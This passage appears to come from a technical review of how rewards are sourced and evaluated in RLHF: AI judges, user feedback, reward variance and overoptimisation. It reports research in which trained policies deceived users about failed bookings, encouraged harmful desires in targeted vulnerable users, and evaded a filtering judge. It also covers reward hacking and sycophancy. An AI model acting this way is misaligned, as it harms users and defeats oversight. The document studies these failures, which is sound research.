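
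Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, do without both a reward model and an implicit reward. "Zeroth-order" means that the method finds the direction of improvement by trying nearby policies instead of calculating derivatives of a reward. Each update has five steps:

1. Make a second version of the policy by changing its weights slightly in a random direction.
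2. Sample N outputs from each version and pair them up.
3. Ask M people which output in each pair is better.
4. Use the link function to turn the share who prefer the altered version's output into a gap in reward.
5. Average the gaps over all pairs. If the average is positive, move the weights in the direction of the random change, and if it is negative, move them the opposite way.

The method needs no formula for the whole reward function, only an estimate of whether one small change helps. Zhang and Ying prove that the expected squared gradient of the policy's true value is at most on the order of

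Hd/T + d²√(log M)/√M + Hd√d/√N

where d is the number of weights, H is the number of actions in each output, and T is the number of updates. A squared gradient close to zero means that small changes to the weights bring almost no improvement. The policy may still be far from the best one.

More updates shrink the first term, more raters per pair shrink the second, and more pairs per update shrink the third. To bring the whole sum down to a target ε, the number of updates must grow like Hd/ε, raters per pair like d⁴/ε² and pairs per update like H²d³/ε². Multiplying these gives the number of human judgements:

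d⁸H³/ε⁵, times a logarithmic factor

Halving ε therefore multiplies the upper limit on the number of judgements the method needs by at least 32, and doubling the number of weights multiplies it by at least 256. For a language model with a billion weights, d⁸ is 10⁷². Real tasks may require far fewer judgements, but this limit gives no reason to expect that people could train a large language model this way.

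Zhang and Ying tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with randomly placed rewards and penalties. The agent chose one of four directions at each of 20 steps, but moved the opposite way 40% of the time. The policy had only 100 parameters. For every update, 1,000 simulated raters judged each of 1,000 pairs, which would take human raters more than 16,000 hours at one judgement per minute.

| Method | Average total reward (each ± 0.09) |
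|---|---|
| Zeroth-order policy gradient | 1.94 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 |
| DPO with new comparisons during training | 1.71 |
| DPO | −4.13 |

The margin over the reward model was small, and the error ranges overlap. The margin was larger, 2.02 against 1.63, in a test with 100 raters per pair and a different link function, although the policy's quality fluctuated more during training. DPO did badly partly because its derivation assumes that the agent's choices fully determine what happens next, which is true when a language model writes one reply to a prompt but not on this grid.

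This method removes the learned proxy, leaving only the difference between what raters choose and what developers want. But it brings back the expense that reward models were meant to avoid. *JudgeLM* (2023) put the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgements at about $4,000, or 4 cents each. At that price, using an AI judge for the million judgements in one update would cost $40,000.

### AI judges in place of raters or reward models

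An AI judge is a language model that evaluates an output using context such as the prompt and a set of instructions. The instructions can state the standard for judging outputs, which a reward model learns from comparisons. Developers can therefore change what a judge rewards by editing its instructions, without collecting new comparisons.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two main ways to use an AI judge. In one, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten answers to 4,950 for a hundred. In the other, the judge scores each answer separately. This requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when developers replace the judge.

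An AI judge can replace human raters by supplying the comparisons used to fit a reward model. It can also replace the reward model by scoring replies during training, or do both. Human judgement then enters through the judge's instructions and what it learned in its own training.

The first large comparison of these arrangements with RLHF, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), produced results favourable to AI feedback. The researchers fitted one reward model to human comparisons and another to a language model's comparisons. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on human feedback to those from a supervised policy 73% of the time, and the figure for AI feedback was 71%. When people compared the two trained policies directly, each won half the time. In a test of harmlessness, people judged 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained on AI feedback, against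 76% from the one trained on human feedback. Lee and colleagues also had the language model score replies during training, with no reward model, and this worked better than fitting a reward model to its comparisons.

*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also cites a later test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10, but a comparison with human scores showed that it distinguished only three levels of quality. If a policy were trained on the full scale, some differences in its reward, such as between a 7 and a 9, would therefore have little to do with quality.

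### Biases in AI judges

Random errors in a judge's verdicts average out over many replies, but the policy can exploit biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured whichever answer came second. The paper also used 120 comparisons by a Llama model to find the best items in a set. Choosing the comparisons more efficiently raised the share of top items found only from 50% to 51%, because it refined a ranking that bias had made wrong. Correcting for bias raised the share to 61%, and doing both raised it to 82%. A frontier judge found all of the top items for about 42 cents.

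Developers can detect an AI judge's position bias without human labels by swapping the two answers and checking whether the verdict changes. Swapping doesn't reveal a preference for long answers, because a judge with that preference picks the longer one in either position, just as an unbiased judge would if that answer were better.

Telling AI judges about a bias can make them more accurate. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 95% on tests of three out of seven biases with no special instructions. The smaller Gemma 4 26B was right 51% of the time on a test for authority bias, but 75% of the time when its prompt described the bias. When it reviewed its first verdict for signs of favouring long answers, its accuracy on the test for that bias rose from 76% to 92%. Both remedies require developers to know which bias to look for, and a policy in training may learn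 to exploit one that nobody has identified.

AI judges' bias towards their own work doesn't seem to shrink as models become more capable. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that more advanced models were no less biased in this way, and sometimes more so.

This preference has several possible causes. A model may favour text that is familiar to it, or it may write in the style it also rates highly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found another influence. When models were told they were a different model, their preference followed the assigned identity. Hiding the author's name might reduce that effect, but it wouldn't stop a judge from favouring a style it shares with the policy. This is a particular risk when the judge and policy come from the same family of models, since training would then strengthen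 habits the judge already has.

### Checking a judge against human labels

Even without a preference for its own work, a judge's average score can mislead. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for a judge that marks replies acceptable or unacceptable:

share the judge accepts = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the share of replies that are actually acceptable, q₁ is the share of acceptable replies that the judge accepts, and q₀ is the share of unacceptable replies that it rejects. If θ is 60%, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 70%, the judge accepts 66% of replies.

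*Noisy but Valid* (2026) corrects this by using a small set of human-labeled replies to estimate how often the judge accepts good and bad replies. In the example, those rates are 90% and 30%, so the true share of good replies is (66 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 60%.

Training can make those rates out of date. Suppose the policy learns to write bad replies that look good, so the judge now rejects only 30% of the bad ones. It accepts 82% of all replies, although still only 60% are acceptable. Correcting with the old rates would put the true share at 87%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 82%. Developers need fresh human labels on the new policy's replies to discover this.

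*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when an AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its judgments can reduce the number of correct labels needed by more than half.

The number of human labels saved depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the correct ones. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the usual correction reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction equal to the square of that correlation. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are right 80% of the time. In the best case, the judge's only mistakes are rejections of correct answers. The squared correlation is then 0.375, so developers need 625 human labels instead of 1,000. If the judge wrongly accepts as many answers as it wrongly rejects,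 they need about 860.

The theorem is about measuring a model, so it doesn't limit how much a policy can learn from a judge. But it does apply to checking whether a policy has improved once it is as good as its judge, which is the check developers would most want to make. A judge that is much more accurate than the policy, perhaps because it can run code or look up facts, can save more labels.

### Training on users' reactions

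Companies can also train models on feedback from users. Ratings such as a thumbs-up cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the product is meant to help. But users see only part of what a model does, and its replies can influence their ratings.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a policy might learn from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They then trained it without a reward model, making conversations with especially good ratings more likely and those with especially bad ratings less likely, and repeated the process with the updated policy.

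| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage violence, drug use or theft |
| Booking a ticket with a faulty tool | No mention of the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to steer users away from booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
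| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every user gave ratings that rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users rate this way. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the policy learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful desires, while it answered everyone else appropriately. The result didn't depend on labelling these users as gullible.

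A problem confined to 2% of users would hardly change an average rating. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity also did not detect it, giving scores no different from those of the original model.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Replacing up to 75% of the training data with existing safety data did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the policy stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead, because training now favoured harmful behaviour that the judge was less likely to catch.

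A policy can also fool paid raters, but it usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. A user's messages may reveal a personal weakness that the policy can adapt to.

The users in these experiments were all simulated and behaved as the researchers had instructed. The experiments therefore show what a policy can learn if some users give such ratings, but they don't measure how many real users do.

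Companies have since reported training on users' real reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025) describes one such system in the code editor Cursor, where a model suggests edits that programmers can accept or reject. An accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 25%. The company released each new version of the model to users and collected their reactions within about two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

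Cursor did not need to predict users' choices because users reacted to the policy's own outputs throughout training. This is possible because the suggestions are short, users react to them immediately, and reacting is part of their work. Acceptance is still a proxy for useful code, since a programmer may accept an edit that contains a bug.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, then trained a policy on that prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in live tests, but the policy could exploit the love-reaction score, and the researchers had to balance it against the others. Training on users' reactions was probably one cause of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

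### Where developers still use reward models

Developers now tend to choose a source of reward to suit the task. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, describes three sources for training general abilities. Rules score replies on requirements that a program can check, such as format. Where a reference answer exists, a language model scores the reply by comparing it with that answer. A reward model trained on human preference data scores replies to the remaining prompts.

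In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks. For general tasks, a language model graded each reply against a written rubric specific to the prompt. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use AI judges' verdicts in reward modelling, in filtering synthetic data and elsewhere in post-training, and some newer judges carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict.

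Rubrics work best when people can say in advance what a good reply must contain. Raters can often recognise good humour or a well-judged tone without being able to write down the criteria, so a reward model fitted to their comparisons still has an advantage for judging these qualities.

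## Why agreement with raters does not show how well a reward model teaches

Developers often choose a reward model by checking how well it predicts which replies people prefer. This check is easy to run because it needs only labelled comparisons and no policy training. But a reward model that predicts preferences well can still teach a particular policy slowly or teach it the wrong things.

### Ranking accuracy and how benchmarks measure it

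Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a reward model gives the preferred reply the higher score. Random guessing would get about 50%. Only the order of the two scores counts, so a reward model that scores the preferred reply 0.01 points higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 5 points higher.

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024), which includes comparisons between a good answer and one with a subtle but checkable fault, such as a bug or a wrong fact. Reward models soon scored close to the maximum. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists a score of 95.0% for one, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B.

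*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. In five of the six subject areas, the reward model must score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. INF-ORM scores 76.5% on this version. Part of the drop comes from the format. If a reward model ranked 95% of pairs correctly and its errors were independent, it would put the right answer above all three wrong ones only 86% of the time. The rest of the drop presumably comes from harder material.

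*Skill-RM* (2026) gives recent scores on RewardBench 2 and two other accuracy benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 75.4% | 70.2% |
| RRM-32B | 70.1% | 85.4% | 76.0% |

The ranking of the four models depends on the benchmark. RRM-32B ranks last on RewardBench 2 but second on the other two. Averages also hide weaknesses. The top model in the table scores 98.4% on RewardBench 2's test of staying on topic, but 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

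These benchmarks mostly use stored answers, which are off-policy for almost anyone who trains on the reward model's scores, meaning that the model being trained did not write them. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models and some written by people. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses answers from 14 models, with GPT-4 as the grader. In a sample checked against human choices, GPT-4's labels matched 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness, so a reward model could lose points on RMB by agreeing with people.

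### When only the order of replies matters

Accuracy matters most in best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from a policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, because only the order of the scores affects which reply is kept.

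Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had a single policy write 16 answers to each question in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, then let each of 113 reward models pick the best. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. (The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line.)

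A reward model's accuracy on other models' answers can be a misleading measure of how well it teaches a policy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers models that caption images, retraining a reward model on the policy's own outputs made it better at picking captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy. The paper advises developers to test how well a reward model picks the best of their own policy's samples.

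The largest test with human judges is Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They tested which of 12 metrics of a reward model predict how much people will like the policy trained with it. Seven metrics compared the reward model's judgments with 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 chatbots, and five measured whether it could tell correct answers from incorrect ones in mathematics, coding and other areas with checkable answers.

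They then trained nine policies, one for each of nine reward models. All started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which generated 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring reply to every prompt with a reply from a random place in that model's ranking. They trained each policy on its pairs with DPO and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models. They collected 12,190 votes in six days.

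| Reward model | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| *None (starting policy)* | *1178* |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The biggest reward model came last, and four of the nine produced no detectable improvement, although Frick and colleagues had chosen them partly for their high RewardBench scores.

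Ranking accuracy on the human votes best predicted a policy's Arena score, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted it less well, since people don't vote on correctness alone. Some metrics that compared the reward model's overall ranking of the 20 chatbots with the human ranking barely predicted it, because a reward model can get the overall ranking right while scoring many individual replies wrongly. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena score.

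The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training.

With only nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing reward models that already scored well on RewardBench also narrowed the range of scores, which makes any correlation with them less reliable. The training method favoured accuracy as a predictor, because each reward model affected its policy only through how it ranked the 16 replies. In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores matter too, because the scores determine the size of each update.

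### Accuracy is a weaker guide for reinforcement learning

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared best-of-n with PPO under controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward model, which stands in for human raters so that researchers can measure a "true" score, while the other nine served as proxies. For each of the 90 resulting pairs, they compared the true reward gained by training on the proxy with the gain from training on the gold model directly.

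Accuracy correlated with the outcome at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. It therefore accounted for only about 41% of the variation under PPO, and proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Measuring accuracy on replies from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve the prediction. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good replies with middling ones, probably because the policy soon stops producing bad replies during training.

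Malik and colleagues also ran PPO on one starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO version trained on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Very low RewardBench 2 scores predicted poor results, but reward models that matched the policy and scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

How well a reward model matched the policy mattered more than its benchmark score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different starting model than the policy or trained on different kinds of prompts, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. Malik and colleagues say accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They recommend applying the method behind a top reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the reward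 model.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, where they report that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness taken from various points in training. The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset and models that were already old, and because the graders were three other reward models with accuracies of 70% to 78%. The most accurate reward models tested were within about a percentage point of their graders' accuracy, so the graders' errors could have produced some of the pattern.

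Later work has found similar reversals. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared AI judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but the verdict-only judges usually trained better policies, as scored by a gold reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily train better policies, and that how easily a policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

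### Reward variance

Exploitable errors are one reason an accurate reward model can teach a policy poorly. Razin and colleagues identify another, which applies even to a reward model that makes no ranking errors. If the model gives similar scores to the replies the policy is likely to produce, the policy has little to learn from.

Reward variance measures this spread. For a given prompt and policy, it is the average squared distance between a reply's score and the policy's average score:

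reward variance = average of (r(x,y) − average r)², over replies y sampled from the policy

The variance of the reward model's scores equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two replies sampled from the policy. Unlike accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, this variance depends on the policy, because replies the policy almost never produces barely affect it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, and two reward models rank them correctly but space them differently:

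| Reply | Evenly spaced model | Bunched model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 0 | 0.9 |
| Abusive | −1 | −1 |

Both reward models have 100% ranking accuracy and the same range of scores. If a policy gives the helpful and vague replies half the time each and almost never gives the abusive one, the reward variance is 0.25 under the evenly spaced model and 0.0025 under the bunched one.

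To see what this does to training, imagine a policy with one adjustable number, called a logit, for each reply. A higher logit makes the reply more probable. Following the exact gradient of the average score, without a KL penalty, changes each logit at the rate

π(y|x) × (r(x,y) − average r)

Under the evenly spaced model, the average score is 0.5, so the helpful reply's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Under the bunched model, the average is 0.95 and the rate is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. Training with the bunched model therefore takes ten times as long to bring the helpful reply to any given frequency. With a KL penalty, the two models would also lead to different final policies. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the bunched model gives the helpful reply 73% of the time, compared with over 99.9% under the evenly spaced one.

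The bunched model is better for training a worse policy. If a policy gives the vague and abusive replies half the time each, the gap between their rewards is 1 point under the evenly spaced model and 1.9 under the bunched one, so the bunched model steers the policy away from abuse almost twice as fast. A benchmark that gives each reward model a single score for all policies can't show that the better reward model depends on the policy.

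Razin and colleagues prove three general results:

- The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is 10 times larger. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy.
- A perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while an almost completely inaccurate one does so quickly.
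- Of two reward models, one can be the better teacher for some starting policies and the other for different ones.

The first result holds because the gradient shrinks with the reward variance. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins. The objective is therefore nearly flat around the policy, and gradient ascent changes the policy very slowly.

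The inaccurate reward model in the second result scores one excellent reply far above the others and may rank all the rest backwards. With 1,000 possible replies, it could get as few as 0.2% of pairs right. The policy still improves quickly if it already produced the excellent reply sometimes, because it moves straight to that reply. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models do not teach badly in general. At nearly any level of accuracy, some reward models teach well and others badly.

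All three proofs assume that training follows the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from samples. The second and third also assume a policy with a separate logit for every reply, as in the example, so what the policy learns about one reply does not carry over to similar ones.

### Stretching the scores

Multiplying the bunched model's scores by ten would restore the 1-point gap between the helpful and vague replies, but it would also amplify the noise in estimates of the gradient. When the gradient is small, an estimate from a few samples may be mostly noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

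A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does something similar automatically. It samples several replies to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). In the three-reply example, the helpful reply would then have about the same advantage over the vague one under either reward model.

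Researchers disagree about whether the division helps. Ge (2026) proves in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that it can speed up training under mild conditions, though its effect was statistically undetectable in 7-billion-parameter models. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a minimum noise level for the updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so prompts with tightly clustered scores produce the least reliable updates. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) suggests that dividing helps when small differences in score are reliable and hurts when they are mostly noise, which would reconcile these results. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of the policy's replies.

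### Testing accuracy against variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed reward models that differed in both accuracy and variance. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and used its scores to relabel comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model they had first trained to follow instructions.

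The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons between the starting policy's replies and comparisons between UltraFeedback's own replies, which came from elsewhere. They made a sixth reward model artificially by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping the scores in the same order. They also put all the scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
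|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy comparisons | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| *ArmoRM (true reward)* | *0.256* | *100%* | *100%* |

They then trained the policy on each reward model's scores in three separate runs and measured how much the true reward had risen after one pass through the prompts. Across the six reward models, the gain correlated at 0.834 with reward variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with off-policy accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.940. The perfectly accurate model with small gaps between its scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy could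 raise the true reward more than training on ArmoRM's own scores.

The artificial model has a large influence on these correlations. Among the other five, variance and on-policy accuracy fall together, so those five alone could not have shown which one mattered. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement and that the relationship depends on which reward models are compared. The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy is therefore not evidence that developers should want less of it. The table does give a reason to distrust off-policy accuracy, because the ordinary reward model that would have ranked first on a benchmark of other models' replies had the lowest on-policy accuracy and the lowest variance of the five.

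High reward variance helps a policy change, but accuracy determines whether the change is an improvement, and accuracy became more important as training continued. With the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM's scores and sometimes fell, which is overoptimization. More accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true reward while changing the starting policy less.

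A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. Which reward model raised the true reward most depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and there was no corresponding gain in true reward.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

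Ranking accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by how they affect the true reward during training. Its analysis starts from the same rule for changing logits, in which a reply's effect depends on its probability and on whether its score is above or below the policy's current average.

A wrong score is usually harmless if it falls below the average. For example, if a bad reply deserves −0.5 and gets −0.9 when the average is 0, training makes it less likely either way. But a wrong score below the average does harm if the reply is actually the best one, because training then makes the best reply less likely.

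The other error that can be harmless is a wrong score for a reply that the starting policy almost never produces. Because the reply's probability multiplies its effect, even a large error barely changes the early updates. An overrated reply can still become a problem if it is not rare enough or training lasts long enough, as with the invented citations that began at 1% and took over. In the theorem by Shang and colleagues, the probability below which an error is guaranteed to be harmless shrinks exponentially with training time. For an error of 1 point and standard-sized features, the theorem guarantees that the policy changes by no more than 1% in one unit of idealised time only if the reply's starting probability is below about one in a million. Each further unit of time makes that threshold 22,000 times smaller.

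A reward model can teach better by underrating a mediocre reply. Suppose that the best reply has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a bad one −1, as in the simulations by Shang and colleagues. The starting policy gives the best reply 1% of the time, the mediocre one 20% and the bad one 79%, so the average reward is −0.62. Each reply's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. This rate is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre reply and only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one, so the policy moves quickly towards the mediocre reply.

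The policy may then get stuck on the mediocre reply. Once it gives that reply 99% of the time and the best one 0.5%, the average reward is about 0.79, and the best reply's logit rises at around 0.001, about 16 times more slowly than at the start. If the reward model had wrongly scored the mediocre reply at −1, only the best reply would have been above average from the start, and the policy would have gone directly to it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best reply is rare enough at the start.

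The same mechanism creates a harmful error that is easy to miss. A middling score for a bad but common reply can slow the policy's improvement, even though a better reply scores higher.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the reply with a verb, and either gave half the reward for each instruction or rewarded only replies that followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting policy, half rewards could lead it to learn only that one, while all-or-nothing rewards could lead it to learn both. When the instructions were about equally easy, either scheme tended to work. All-or-nothing rewards need a starting policy that sometimes succeeds completely, because otherwise every reply scores zero and the rewards have no variance.

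The proofs cover a much simpler setting than RLHF, with a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy that computes each reply's logit as a weighted sum of fixed features. The result about mediocre replies also assumes that replies share no features. If the mediocre reply resembles the best one, learning it may help the policy find the best one, so underrating it could backfire.

### Accuracy measures that depend on the policy

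Shang and colleagues used their analysis to design a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy. It does not penalize a wrong ranking if all the rejected replies score below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make those replies more common. Developers must sample replies from the policy to estimate that average, but this takes little compute compared with a training run.

Shang and colleagues trained four policies, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on the scores of 13 reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. The harm-aware measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than standard accuracy did. Yet in the main experiments, no version of accuracy had a correlation with this gain above 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Also weighting replies by how likely the policy was to produce them brought no consistent improvement. Accuracy on RewardBench 2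 predicted the gain much less well than accuracy on comparisons of replies to the training prompts. They suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward, whatever formula is applied to them.

Some reward models are AI judges that write out their reasons before choosing a reply, so developers can check the reasons as well as the choice. In *R-Align* (2026), the accuracy of such judges on the HelpSteer3 benchmark ranged from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of only 0.366 with the quality of the policies they trained. A score that also measured whether the judges' reasons were sound had a correlation of 0.947. A judge that picks the right reply for a bad reason, such as the reply's length, will probably favour the wrong one when the policy starts to write longer replies. Ordinary reward models output only a number, so developers have no written reasons to check.

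## What happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a reward model

A reward model that favours long replies can still improve a policy at first, because longer replies may be better up to a point. If training continues, the policy keeps adding words after they have stopped helping. Its score then rises while the quality of its replies falls, which is called overoptimisation.

### Overoptimization, overfitting and bad goals

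Overoptimisation can happen without overfitting, which is a failure to generalise from a sample to new cases of the same kind. An overfitted reward model predicts its training comparisons much better than new comparisons of similar replies, so testing it on held-out comparisons detects the problem. An overfitted policy earns high scores on its training prompts but not on new ones. When a policy is overoptimised, the reward model may still do well on held-out comparisons, because they come from the same early policies as its training data, and the policy may earn high scores on new prompts too. But those scores no longer track the quality of the replies the policy now writes.

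A badly chosen goal makes the labels themselves wrong, for example when raters follow instructions that differ from what the developers want. Training directly on the raters' scores would not fix this, and collecting more comparisons would only make the reward model learn the wrong goal more accurately.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use the wider term "reward hacking" for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward, and they prove that almost no proxy is unhackable when the policy can assign any probabilities to its outputs.

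Even a proxy that ranks every reply correctly can fail this test. Suppose three replies have true rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. If a policy switches from always giving the middle reply to giving the best one 60% of the time and the worst one 40%, its average proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.2, while its average true reward falls from 1.9 to 1.2. Further training would lead the policy to always give the best reply, so the loss here would be temporary. The theorem shows that a harmful policy change like this exists for nearly every reward model, but not that training will produce it.

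### Human judgements of over-trained policies

Early evidence that training takes such a route came from human raters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the starting policy than others. Raters then compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posts' authors.

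Raters liked the summaries more after the policy was lightly trained against the reward model. With further training, their preference for the policy's summaries fell behind what the reward model predicted and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' preferences.

Raters agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, and a later version of the project's reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with them nearly as often. But it undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it, a weakness that a policy could exploit. People preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

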